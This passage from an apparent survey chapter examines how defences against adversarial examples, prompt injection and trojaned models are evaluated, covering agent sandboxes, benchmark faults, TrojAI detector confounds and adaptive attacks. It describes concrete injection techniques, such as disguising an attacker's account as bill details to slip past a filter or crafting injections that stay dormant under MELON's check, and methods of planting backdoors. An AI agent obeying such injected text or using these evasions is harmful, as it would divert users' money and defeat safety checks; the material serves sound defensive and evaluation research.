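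If the software that renders a patch leaves out glare or the limits of a colour printer, an attack that succeeds in the test may fail on the street. Rendering can also make the attack harder. A gradient-based attack has to compute gradients through the rendering step, and only one of Armory's two baseline attacks on the pedestrian tracker has a rendering step that allows this. A tester who ran only the other attack might credit the defence with resistance that came from the renderer.

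### Sandboxes for agents

A test environment for an agent has to respond to what the agent does. InjecAgent, an early benchmark for prompt injection, gives the agent prewritten tool results, so its actions don't affect what it receives next. The tester can check whether the agent follows the injected instructions, but not whether it would have finished the user's task.

AgentDojo, which researchers have used widely since 2024, puts the agent in a sandbox, a simulated world unconnected to real accounts. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent as running a real task loop in which its tool calls change the state of the sandbox. If the agent pays a bill, the payment appears in the simulated account. *PI-Hunter* (2026) lists the four settings: a bank account, a Slack workspace with web browsing, an office suite with email, calendar and files, and a travel-booking service.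 The tester plants the attacker's instruction in a resource such as a message or a file, and the agent encounters the instruction when it uses a tool to read that resource. Afterwards, software checks separately whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's.

*AgentDyn* (2026) extends this design to shopping, GitHub and everyday errands, with 60 user tasks, 28 attacker tasks and 560 test cases that combine them. The user tasks require the agent to change its plan as it learns more. The injections contain no information specific to the user, on the grounds that most attackers target many people at once and don't know who they will reach.

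According to *StepGuard* (2026), the tasks in AgentDyn also include helpful instructions from third parties. If a user asks an agent to install a program by following the steps on its project page, a defence that deletes every instruction in outside text would block every injection but also delete the installation steps. A benchmark in which all outside instructions are malicious would not expose this problem.

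The choice of user tasks also affects the attack success rate. Ma and colleagues divide tasks by how much the user leaves open. The user may specify the whole action ("pay Anna £50"), leave the details to a document ("pay this bill") or leave even the action open ("do what the email asks"). Attacks succeeded much more often in the last case. A benchmark built mostly from fully specified tasks will therefore make agents look safer than they are for users who delegate more.

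Newer sandboxes copy real services more closely. DTap, which Ma and colleagues also describe, has more than fifty simulated environments in fourteen fields, including imitations of Google Workspace, PayPal and Slack.

### Faults in prompt-injection benchmarks

Mistakes in a sandbox can look like properties of the agent. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, found several such mistakes while testing two simple defences that require no retraining, which they call firewalls. The Minimizer removes information the tool doesn't need from the agent's outgoing tool calls. The Sanitizer is an extra call to a language model, which receives the user's request and a tool's output, removes anything from the output that looks like an injection and passes on the rest.

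The Sanitizer did remarkably well on all four benchmarks in the study. The fourth, τ-bench, normally measures how well agents serve customers, and the researchers added attacks to it. These are the results with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024:

| Benchmark | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Sanitizer | User tasks completed under attack, no defence | User tasks completed under attack, Sanitizer |
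|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 57.7% | 0.0% | 50.0% | 69.2% |
| Agent Security Bench | 68.8% | 16.3% | 68.8% | 63.4% |
| InjecAgent (basic attacks) | 8.3% | 0.3% | not measured | not measured |
| τ-bench | 56.1% | 0.0% | 47.4% | 63.9% |

Other lightweight defences had mixed results. Repeating the user's request after each tool result cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 27.8% but made no difference on Agent Security Bench. With the Minimizer alone, the attack success rate on AgentDojo was 18.2%.

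Bhagwatkar and colleagues took the Sanitizer's success mainly as evidence that the benchmarks were too easy, and looked for faults in them. In several AgentDojo tasks, the injected text replaced information the agent needed. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill and the injection has overwritten the amount, even an agent that ignores the attacker can't pay the bill. The benchmark then counts the failure as damage from the attack.

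Some of AgentDojo's success checks were also too strict. In one task, the agent has to summarise an article and send the summary to a colleague. The check requires the colleague's inbox to contain exactly one new message, so an agent that sends the correct summary and then a second message fails.

Agent Security Bench had a more serious fault. After the agent chooses tools for each part of a task, the benchmark adds the attacker's tool to the selection, whether or not the agent chose it. Any use of that tool counts as a successful attack, so the results partly reflect the benchmark's own interference. Its tools also return fixed answers regardless of the input, and the agent gets credit just for calling the right ones. Some models got perfect scores by calling every tool at every step.

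The researchers repaired AgentDojo by moving its injections so that they no longer destroyed information the agent needed, and by rewriting the checks to test whether the user's goal was met. Without an attack, the undefended agent completed 83.0% of tasks on the original version and 82.0% on the repaired one. Under one standard attack, it completed 60.9% on the original and 72.2% on the repaired version. The drop under attack therefore shrank from 22.1 to 9.8 percentage points, so more than half of the apparent damage had come from faults in the benchmark. The attack success rate hardly changed, from 34.2% to 34.3%, because these faults affected the measurement of the user's task and not the attacker's.

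Agent Security Bench forces the attacker's tool on the agent, and most of its attacks succeeded only because of this. When the agent could choose freely from all the tools, including the attacker's, the attack success rate fell from 73.6% to 9.3%. Bhagwatkar and colleagues recommend that researchers stop using scores from this benchmark and from InjecAgent, which doesn't measure whether the agent is still useful.

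The Sanitizer also looks worse on the repaired AgentDojo. Under attack, the agent completed about as many tasks with it (72.6%) as without it (72.2%). Without an attack, the Sanitizer reduced completion from 82.0% to 67.1%. The success rate of attacks against it stayed near zero after the repairs, but this depended on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, many of which have obvious formatting. In a series of stronger attacks on the Slack tasks, ending with adaptive ones, 30% succeeded against the Sanitizer.

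### Confounding in the TrojAI datasets

A detector may respond to something other than the attack even when the scoring works correctly. TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, paid teams to build software that inspects a finished model and estimates the probability that it contains a trojan. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues report in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the testers produced 19,264 models for this purpose, about half of them with trojans. The models ranged from small malware classifiers to language models with 9 billion parameters.

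In the early image rounds, the testers pasted traffic signs onto street photographs and planted trojans much as in Armory's traffic-sign scenario, with a coloured polygon as the trigger. They often also put the polygon on signs it wasn't meant to affect and left those signs correctly labelled. Otherwise, the model might have learned to treat the polygon itself as a sign, rather than as something that changed the meaning of one particular sign.

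A badly trained model may make consistent mistakes, just as one with a trojan does, and even a well-trained model may be vulnerable to evasion attacks, so a detector that searches for patches that reliably change a model's answer can flag a clean model. If the models with trojans were less accurate than the clean ones, a detector could do well just by recognising inaccurate ones.

The testers made the models as accurate and as resistant to evasion as they reasonably could. They set aside another 28,235 models, which either missed the accuracy standard or were surplus. False alarms still caused trouble throughout the programme, so the teams had to add filters to remove them.

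The method of planting a trojan can also leave clues that a real attacker might avoid. In one language-model round, the testers trained the trigger phrase into the models so strongly that a model given the first word of the phrase would complete the rest. This made the trojan very easy to find, so they developed a subtler method. In some later image rounds, they added trojans to models that were already trained. The weights then differed little between models, which made trojans easier to find for detectors that look for unusual weights.

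### What moved the detectors' accuracy

The testers then examined which properties of a model affected how well detectors worked. They selected detectors that had performed well and trained a decision tree for each to predict, from a model's properties, whether the detector would judge the model correctly. They measured how much each property contributed to the tree's predictions and compared the detectors' accuracy on models with different values of that property.

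In the August 2022 round, which used models that locate objects in pictures, the number of epochs, or passes through the training data, affected the detectors' accuracy most. The detectors were right about 94% of the time on models trained for fewer than four epochs and 75% on the rest. Accuracy also varied with the learning rate, a setting that controls how quickly a model changes during training, from 85% on models with higher rates to 68% on those with the lowest. A buyer checking a model may not know its learning rate or how many epochs it was trained for, so a detector's average score could be a poor guide to how well it will work on that model.

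There are reasons to be cautious about these results. The same chapter of the report also lists the number of epochs among the factors that had no effect. The margins of error are about one percentage point, but they were calculated as if the roughly 10,000 judgements were independent. The judgements came from 70 detectors examining the same 144 models, so if a few of those models were unusual in some other way, all 70 detectors could have misjudged them.

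An effect could also reverse direction between rounds. In February 2021, detectors did worse on image classifiers with lower accuracy, whereas in September 2022 they did worse on those with higher accuracy. The detectors, the kinds of model and the balance of the dataset had all changed by then.

Fog and rain show why a testbed needs balanced numbers of models at each setting. The testers added artificial weather to the training pictures, but in the February 2021 round they didn't control how often it appeared in each model's pictures. The detectors seemed to do worse on models trained with little fog or rain, but the numbers of models with high and low settings were so uneven that Reese and colleagues could draw no meaningful conclusion. In September 2022, the testers controlled how often the weather appeared, and the pattern reversed, with accuracy of 86.7% on models trained with little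 fog and 83.9% on those trained with more.

A made-up example shows how an uncontrolled setting can mislead. In September 2022, detectors were right about 76% of the time on models with fewer than 15 classes and 87% on models with more. Suppose that 90% of the foggy models have few classes, compared with 10% of the clear ones, and that fog itself makes no difference. The detectors' accuracy will then be

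$$0.9\times76\%+0.1\times87\%\approx77\%$$

on the foggy models and

$$0.1\times76\%+0.9\times87\%\approx86\%$$

on the clear ones. Fog will appear to cost nine percentage points. If the tester gives both groups the same mix of classes, the difference disappears.

The testers could not train enough models to balance every setting. In the February 2021 round, they counted about 900 million combinations after dropping irrelevant and overlapping settings, but had analysed only about 300 models. Training even a simple image model took 5 to 10 hours on an expensive graphics processor. So they chose which settings to balance, using software to identify the combinations that would fill the most important gaps.

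The testers also tried running older detectors on the September 2022 models to see whether detectors had improved over time. But they had upgraded PyTorch, the library used to build the models. Each team had submitted its detector in a container, which preserves a program and its libraries, and the older versions of PyTorch in those containers couldn't load the new files. To compare detectors across several years, testers also have to keep the data format stable or convert the new models for the old software.

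### Control conditions

A control condition is an extra run that helps the tester separate the effect under study from other effects. Armory includes two for defences that try to remove poisoned examples from the training data. A random filter discards examples without trying to identify the poison, while a perfect filter removes exactly the poisoned ones. The perfect filter needs to know which examples are poisoned, which no real defence does, so Armory's developers put it in the scenario's own code, where that information is available.

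Suppose a backdoor works 90% of the time without a filter, 85% with the random filter and 5% with the perfect one. A new defence that reduces the rate to 80% does little better than throwing away data at random. If the backdoor still appears to work 60% of the time after the perfect filter, something else must be causing the errors, because the model was trained without any poisoned data. Perhaps the trigger covers so much of the traffic sign that the model can't classify it.

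Similar controls could have exposed the faults in the agent benchmarks. A tester could write a script that performs the user's task correctly and ignores all injections. If the script fails when the tester adds an injection, as it would with AgentDojo's overwritten bills, the benchmark is at fault. A script that calls every tool without reading anything should get a low score, but in Agent Security Bench it could get full marks. The helpful instructions in AgentDyn act as a control for the defence, because a good defence should let them through.

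Controls can be faulty. In TrojAI's March 2021 round, some of the supposedly clean models turned out to be poisoned, so a detector that correctly flagged one would have lost marks. Reese and colleagues left the round out of their sensitivity analysis for this reason and because the teams had solved it immediately.

### Isolation

A test environment also has to keep the software it runs from reaching the outside world. TrojAI's testers ran other people's software, which they call "somewhat untrusted code", on government computers. They put each team's container inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own share of the processor, memory and disk. One network connected the virtual machines to the host computer and another connected them to the internet. The testers disabled the internet connection during each run, and the host collected the results afterwards.

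Keeping the detectors offline protected the results as well as the computers, because a detector with internet access might fetch outside help or send out the hidden test models. But it also meant that teams couldn't watch their software run or fix it when it failed. They could first try it on a separate server with a small set of public models, which caught many mistakes before the official evaluation. NIST's *System Architecture* limits official runs to 36 hours.

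Isolation matters even more for agents because their actions can affect other people. A simulated bank account offers little protection if the agent can also reach the internet. In July 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed that misconfigured evaluations had reached real organisations.

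## Choosing an attacker strong enough to test the defence

An attack can fail because the defence worked or because the attack was poor, and the score is the same either way. A successful attack is easier to interpret. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* points out that an attacker needs only one way past a defence, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. Carlini and colleagues therefore advise developers who have just finished a defence to try as hard as they can to break it. A failed attack is better evidence for the defence if the attacker was strong and the tester has checked that the attack worked as intended.

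### From fixed attacks to human experts

The weakest attacker in common use is a fixed set of attacks, such as a file of injections that worked against last year's models. It takes few resources to run and gives every defence the same test. It can also expose a bad defence, since one that can't stop known attacks is unlikely to stop new ones. Passing is much weaker evidence about a defence than failing. Carlini and colleagues call resistance to an attacker who doesn't know about the defence "an absolute bare-minimum". In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner used such an attacker to show that some defences failed even that test. They later regretted not making this purpose explicit, and asked others to stop citing the work as support for testing against uninformed attackers.

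A generic optimiser searches for a new attack on each system, but its designers chose its method and settings before the defence existed. It may therefore work badly against a new defence, even if it was the best attack on older ones. It can also need many queries. GCG, a well-known optimiser for attacking language models, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 in total, to find a suffix of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words).

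To adapt an attack, the tester studies the defence, asks why it might stop existing attacks, and changes the attack accordingly. This takes skill and time, and two testers may produce attacks of very different strength.

Human experts can also write attacks by hand. This rarely makes sense for image classifiers, because a simple program can adjust thousands of pixels far better than a person can. With language models, however, experts still find attacks where programs fail, according to Nasr and colleagues. Large tests with people are expensive and can't be repeated exactly. People also differ in skill, and a mediocre attacker may do worse than a good program, so a test with people isn't automatically the hardest one.

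### The loop that attacks share

Apart from fixed sets, most attacks repeat four steps described by Nasr and colleagues. The attacker proposes one or more inputs, scores them against the defended system, selects the most promising, and uses them to update how it proposes the next ones.

For image classifiers, the standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts near the original image $x$, whose true label is $y$, and repeats the step

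$$x_{i+1}=\mathrm{Proj}_B\big(x_i+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_i}L(x_i,y))\big).$$

The gradient of the classifier's error $L$ shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the error. The attack changes every pixel by the step size $\alpha$ in that direction. If a pixel's total change exceeds the attack budget, $\mathrm{Proj}_B$ reduces it to the limit. Suppose a pixel starts with a brightness of 0.50, the step size is 0.01 and the budget is 0.03. Three brightening steps take the pixel to 0.53, its upper limit.

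Text is harder to search with gradients because one word can't be changed into another in small steps. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on language models still unreliable and recommend methods that work on the text directly. These methods usually use another language model to propose new wordings and revise them after seeing the results.

Whether the search succeeds depends largely on how the attacker scores candidates. An attacker who learns only that every candidate failed can't tell which ones came close, and the search becomes random guessing. The score also has to reward candidates for getting past the whole defence. Suppose a detector checks every image before it reaches a classifier. An attacker who scores candidates only by the classifier's error may settle on an image that fools the classifier but that the detector catches. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in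 *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, call such a score inconsistent, because even a perfect optimiser could maximise it without producing a successful attack.

### Defences that hid the gradient

The danger of relying on generic optimisers became clear in 2018. By then, developers routinely tested image defences with gradient attacks such as PGD, and many defences seemed to withstand them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from papers accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven worked by depriving the attack of a useful gradient, which made successful attacks harder to find but did not eliminate them.

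Some of these defences included a step with no usable gradient. For example, suppose a defence rounds the brightness of each pixel to the nearest tenth. A very small change usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But a slightly larger change can still push a pixel over the boundary to the next tenth, so the image may be as easy to attack as before. The researchers' solution was to run the defence normally but replace the awkward step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If the step $g$ changes the image only slightly, the attacker can pretend for this purpose that it changes nothing:

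$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\approx\nabla_z f(z)\big|_{z=g(x)}.$$

Each gradient is then slightly wrong, but over many steps the attack usually succeeds. The method is called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation.

Other defences altered the image at random before classifying it, for example by cropping it differently each time. The gradient for one random crop may be useless for the next, so the attacker averages the gradients over many crops. A few defences passed the image through so many rounds of computation that the gradient nearly vanished or became enormous. The researchers attacked these by rewriting the problem in terms of another variable with a manageable gradient.

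Their attacks defeated six of the seven defences completely and the other one partially, within the threat models that the developers had chosen. The classifier's accuracy under attack was 0% with four of the defences, less than 10% with two, and 55% with one. Adversarial training, one of the two defences that didn't hide the gradient, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the attacks did not invalidate its developers' claims. In the same year, *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* also concluded that much of the reported progress against white-box attackers was illusory, though it found real progress against black-box ones.

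### Thirteen defences that had passed adaptive tests

Developers responded by testing against adaptive attacks. According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost none of the defences published by 2017 had undergone such a test, compared with a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. To check whether these tests were good enough, they chose thirteen recent defences from leading conferences, each illustrating a different idea. Their attacks substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen, in most cases to that of a classifier without the defence. Twelve of the development teams accepted that the attacks worked, and the other didn't reply.

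The attacks used only methods that were already well known. Developers had often reused an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defence on their own defences without considering what needed to change. An attack that overcomes random cropping, for instance, may not evade a detector. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that the research literature was partly to blame, because papers on broken defences usually described only the final attack, not how the researchers had found it. Their paper therefore describes each case from the first reading of the defence to the successful attack.

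Their attacks were also simpler than the developers' own. Some defences combined many components but depended on only one or two, and an attack aimed at those was easier to optimise. Against defences that detect altered images, it often helped to choose an ordinary picture of a different class and make the attacked image resemble it in one of the model's inner layers, which left few detectable signs of alteration.

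One of the thirteen defences, k-Winners Take All, was designed to hide the gradient. It kept the $k$ largest values in each layer of the network and set the rest to zero. A tiny change in the image could alter which values were kept, so the model's output changed abruptly and the gradient could not guide an attack. The choice of search method mattered for this defence and others, and in some of these cases Tramèr and colleagues used queries to the model instead of gradients.

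Several developers had claimed that their defence worked better when combined with adversarial training. In many cases the combination was weaker than adversarial training alone, because the developers had trained the model on a weak attack and it never learned to resist a strong one.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". No single attack would have broken all thirteen defences, and each defence required its own adjustments to the attack.

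### AutoAttack and the case for automation

Croce and Hein (2020) took the opposite approach in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* and automated as much as they could. Their tool, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that need no tuning, the third looks for the smallest change to the image that causes an error, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds.

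Combining attacks helps even when they are equally strong. Suppose two attacks each break 60 of 100 images, but only 40 of those images are the same. Together they break 80, so the classifier's accuracy under attack is 20%, not the 40% measured with either attack alone. Croce and Hein also found classifiers on which some of the attacks failed badly, but at least one always worked well.

AutoAttack became the standard test for image classifiers. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes RobustBench, a leaderboard based on more than 120 defended models, which lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack. The leaderboard also lists each model's lowest known accuracy from any source, since another attack may reduce it further.

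A standard set of attacks makes careless testing less likely, but it is designed before the defence it is used to test. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) tried to automate the work of adapting attacks to a defence. Its tool searches combinations of techniques from earlier adaptive attacks for one that works well against a given defence. In a test on 24 defences, it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more successful inputs than AutoAttack for ten of them, and did similarly or better on the rest. This suggests that adaptation can be partly automated, but such a tool can only recombine known techniques, and a new kind of defence may require one that nobody has written yet.

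After more than a decade of research, few image defences survive strong attacks, and *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) finds serious drawbacks in those that do. Adversarial training still holds up in tests, but it scales poorly to large models, doesn't protect against kinds of change not used in training, and makes the model less accurate on ordinary images. Defences with a mathematical guarantee need a lot of computing power, and the guarantee usually covers only some of the changes that are too small for people to notice.

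### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr and colleagues argue that researchers forgot these lessons when they turned to language models. In October 2025, the team, which included several people who had broken the image defences, tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero.

The twelve defences represent four approaches. Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO change the text the model receives, for example by marking which parts to trust or repeating the user's request. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate detectors for malicious text. Data Sentinel and MELON rely on the attacker not knowing about a hidden test.

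The team used four families of attack, choosing the ones they expected to work best against each defence:

- **Gradients.** They ran GCG, but only against RPO.
- **Reinforcement learning.** A language model wrote an attack, saw the response and its score, and tried again, for up to five rounds. It did this in 32 separate sessions per case, and training then adjusted its weights to favour what had worked. It also received the section of the defence's paper that explains how the defence works. The team used this attack on RPO, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel.
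- **Search.** One language model rewrote the best earlier attempts and another graded the results from 1 to 10, with a limit of 800 queries to the defended system. This attack and the human one covered the other eight defences.
- **People.** More than 500 people took part in an online competition with \$20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and shorter attacks earned more points.

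The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Against RPO, the reinforcement-learning attack succeeded in 98% of cases and the gradient attack in 96%. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded in every case against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported an attack success rate of 2% on the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, the sandbox with simulated bank, email and travel accounts. The search attack raised that rate to 96%.

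Attacks on MELON succeeded more often when the attacker knew how the defence worked. MELON runs the agent twice, once with the user's request and once with a harmless request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from the tools' output and not from the user, so MELON reports an injection. On Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of MELON, because it happened to find injections that worked only in the first run. An attacker with full knowledge of MELON quickly learned to write injections that stayed inactive in the second run, and the success rate rose to 95%.

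The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, show how much each defence changed compared with no defence at all:

| Defence | Success of fixed attack | Success of search attack | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
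| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |

PIGuard did best against the search, but with it in place the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. MELON looked perfect against the fixed attack, but the search got past it almost nine times out of ten.

GPT-5 Mini, an OpenAI model, was harder to attack. The fixed attack never worked on it, even without a defence. The search succeeded 75% of the time without a defence and between 47% and 81% of the time with one. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would give high success rates here too, but they haven't shown it.

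They warn against using their numbers to rank the defences. They tested each defence on the benchmarks its developers had used, sometimes adding others, and chose attacks to suit it, because the aim was to show that existing evaluations were misleading. Small differences in the table above also mean little, because the results of the search varied a lot between runs and, for Protect AI, the team left out some attacker tasks that the detector made impossible.

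The study also omits an important class of defences. In CaMeL and similar systems, the agent plans its tool calls before it reads any outside text, so an injection can't change the plan. Nasr and colleagues left these out because the attack was bound to fail in most of their scenarios, though they note that such defences suit only some tasks and make agents noticeably less useful. Their results therefore apply mainly to defences that depend on a model recognising or resisting malicious text.

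### How much better were the people?

Nasr and colleagues could compare the people in the competition with the search attack in 29 scenarios. In every scenario, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. Three people tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, but the other two did worse than the search.

The 100% figure is due in large part to the number of people attacking, just as a jailbreak method with 392 tries has an advantage over one with a single try. The search ran only once on each scenario, and Nasr and colleagues expect that several independent runs would have helped it considerably. However, nobody told the competitors which defence they were facing, or whether there was one. Expert attackers with full information might have needed far fewer attempts.

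The share of individual submissions that succeeded is even harder to interpret. On one challenge with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller Google model, 9.3% succeeded without a defence and 23.8% with PromptGuard. PromptGuard is unlikely to have helped the attackers, but different people may have tried the two versions, or the same people may have practised on one before the other. A competition is therefore a good way to find out whether a defence can be broken, but its average success rate depends too much on who took part.

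### AutoDojo, a cheap and repeatable attacker

Ma and colleagues released AutoDojo in 2026 to try to make adaptive testing routine. It builds on AgentDojo and AgentDyn. Its attacker has much less information than the one in the study by Nasr and colleagues. It can't see the agent's reasoning, tool calls or defence, and doesn't know which defence is in use. It knows only what general kinds of defence exist and how often each injection succeeds.

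The attacker has to write one injection for a particular place, such as a bill or a hotel review, and that injection is tried with several different user requests. The search can then use the number of successes to compare injections, since one that works for three requests out of ten is clearly better than one that works for none. With only one request, a failed attempt would give the search no information.

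AutoDojo starts with injections from existing attacks and ranks them by success. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, analyses why the top five worked or failed and writes a new one. It does this six times for each combination of place and goal.

Ma and colleagues tested ten defences on five models. Two defences change the prompt, four filter what the agent reads, and four system-level defences restrict what it can do. These are the AgentDojo results with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024:

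| Defence | Kind | Success of fixed attack | Success of AutoDojo | User tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| Reminder | Prompt | 39.3% | 40.4% | 68.4% |
| Spotlighting | Prompt | 51.7% | 46.8% | 59.6% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 54.2% | 49.4% | 63.2% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| ProtectAI | Filter | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| DataFilter | Filter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
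| Progent | System | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| DRIFT | System | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| CaMeL | System | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |
| ROPE | System | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |

PIGuard's results changed the most. It deletes sentences that look like injected instructions, so AutoDojo wrote injections that looked like ordinary data. In one case, the user asked the agent to pay a bill, and the attacker disguised its own account as part of the payment details. PIGuard deleted nothing from the bill, and the agent paid the attacker.

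The result depends heavily on the model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, AutoDojo succeeded 1.8% of the time without any defence and 0.8% of the time against PIGuard, so most of the protection came from the model.

The system-level defences held up best. CaMeL writes a program from the user's request alone and checks where each value in a tool call comes from. ROPE blocks a call if a sensitive value, such as an account number, comes from an untrusted source. Rewording an injection doesn't change where the value came from. Progent limits the agent to tool calls that fit the user's task. DRIFT plans the calls in advance but uses a language model to judge departures from the plan, which may explain why AutoDojo more than doubled the attack success rate against it.

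This protection can make the agent less useful. With CaMeL, GPT-4o-mini completed 26.3% of user tasks, compared with 66.7% without a defence. Progent reduced usefulness only slightly on AgentDojo, but on AgentDyn, where the tasks are more open-ended, it cut the share of completed tasks from 46.7% to 6.7%. ROPE kept most of the agent's usefulness on both benchmarks with GPT-4o-mini, but some of the same researchers developed ROPE, so an independent test would be valuable. To save money, AutoDojo refined its attacks on Progent and DRIFT using versions with a cheaper helper model than the ones in the final test, so those results are a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

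The filters were weakest on tasks where even the choice of action comes from outside text. Against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo succeeded in 54.2% of these cases, compared with 17.3% when the user specified everything. Against ProtectAI, the figures were 45.8% and 3.9%. An injected task doesn't stand out here because the agent has to take its instructions from the outside text. The two higher figures come from only 24 cases based on four user tasks. AgentDyn has 114 such cases, and the pattern appears in its GitHub and shopping tasks but not in its everyday errands.

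Ma and colleagues report that success rates against Progent, DRIFT and ROPE stayed at or below 11% even on open-ended tasks. But their full results show that with DeepSeek-v4-Flash, AutoDojo got past Progent in 5 of 24 open-ended cases (20.8%).

### Cheap attacks or unrestricted ones

Ma and colleagues accept that attackers with full knowledge are a valuable worst-case test, but object that the results of Nasr and colleagues depend partly on people and so can't serve as a repeatable benchmark. This is clearly true of the competition but less true of the search attack, which a program ran, although a person had edited its instructions. Ma and colleagues also consider their own attacker more realistic, since anyone can post a review and rent a language model, while few outsiders can read a detector's internal scores.

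Given the same budget as four earlier adaptive attacks, AutoDojo succeeded against the undefended GPT-4o-mini 52.4% of the time, while the best of the four managed 23.1%. Two of the four, RLHammer and PISmith, train a language model to write injections and normally use much larger budgets. Even when Ma and colleagues gave these two their usual budgets, AutoDojo remained the strongest attack on eight defences. Its results didn't depend much on which model wrote the injections. Against PIGuard, three different models achieved success rates between 24.9% and 28.0%.

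Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether a defence can be broken at all, so they didn't try to make their attack efficient. They argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure if an attacker can break it in a day with a cluster of graphics processors. Cryptographers do rely on attacks needing too much computation, but they mean far more than any existing computer could perform.

A weak attack can make a defence look much safer than it is. Doubling AutoDojo's rounds from six to twelve raised its success rate against PIGuard only from 28.0% to 30.8%. The search by Nasr and colleagues, which had more queries and information, broke PIGuard in 49% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the extra queries and information may not explain the whole gap. Even so, when more rounds barely improve one attack, a stronger attack may still succeed more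 often.

AutoDojo's figures can also be lower than what the same attacker could achieve with no extra effort. On GPT-4o-mini without a defence, its attacker scored 52.4%, against 58.6% for the fixed attack, because Ma and colleagues required it to return a new injection even if one it started with worked better. This let them measure what adaptation adds, but a real attacker would use whichever injection worked. The higher of the two figures is therefore a better minimum estimate of the risk, such as 6.4% for ROPE instead of 4.4%.

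A cheap attack is good for finding weak defences early and for repeating the test whenever the model or defence changes. If it succeeds, the developer knows there is a problem without running an expensive one. But if it fails and the defence is supposed to stop determined attackers, the developer still has to pay for human and automated attacks tailored to how the defence works. CaMeL's 0.0% is more convincing than the same result from a filter would be, because there is also a reason to expect rewording to fail against CaMeL. Even so, an attacker who studied CaMeL's policies might find a gap that six rounds of rewriting would miss.

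Automated attacks are improving quickly. Ma and colleagues also describe IterInject, a 2026 method in which a language model studies the agent's tool calls and response after each failure, then revises the injection. AutoDojo can use new attacks as starting points, so its test should become harder over time. But results from different years will then be comparable only if testers also keep the old version.

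### Checking a failed attack

Before taking a failed attack as evidence for a defence, the tester should check whether the attack behaved sensibly. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists five warning signs for image classifiers:

- An attack with no limit on how much it can change the image doesn't always succeed. It could replace a cat with a dog, so any failure is the attack's fault.
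- A larger budget doesn't increase the success rate.
- An attack that takes a single step does better than one that takes many.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- Random changes succeed where the gradient attack found nothing.

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned such checks into software. Their program looks for six faults in gradient attacks:

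| Fault | How the program detects it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero or can't be computed | Use a smooth approximation |
| Unreliable gradient | Tiny random changes to the image alter the error by 10% or more | Average over many random changes |
| Discarded success | The attack found a successful image but returned a later one that fails | Keep the best image |
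| Stopped too soon | The error was still changing noticeably in the last ten steps | Take more or larger steps |
| Wrong target | The attack fools a simplified copy but not the defended system | Include the whole defence in the search |
| Stuck search | The attack fails even without a limit | Change the score that the attack optimises |

Several of these faults were common. The PGD implementations in the four most popular attack libraries, including the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox that Armory relies on, discarded successful attacks they had found. AutoAttack had a related problem when testers prepared an attack on one model and used it on another. Two published defences were tested against PGD with only 7 and 10 steps, far too few for the attack to converge.

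The last two faults are the hardest to repair, and software can't yet repair them alone. One published test of JPEG compression, for example, computed the attack on a copy of the model without the compression, so the attack could not adapt to the defence. To correct this, somebody has to understand the defence well enough to build it into the search.

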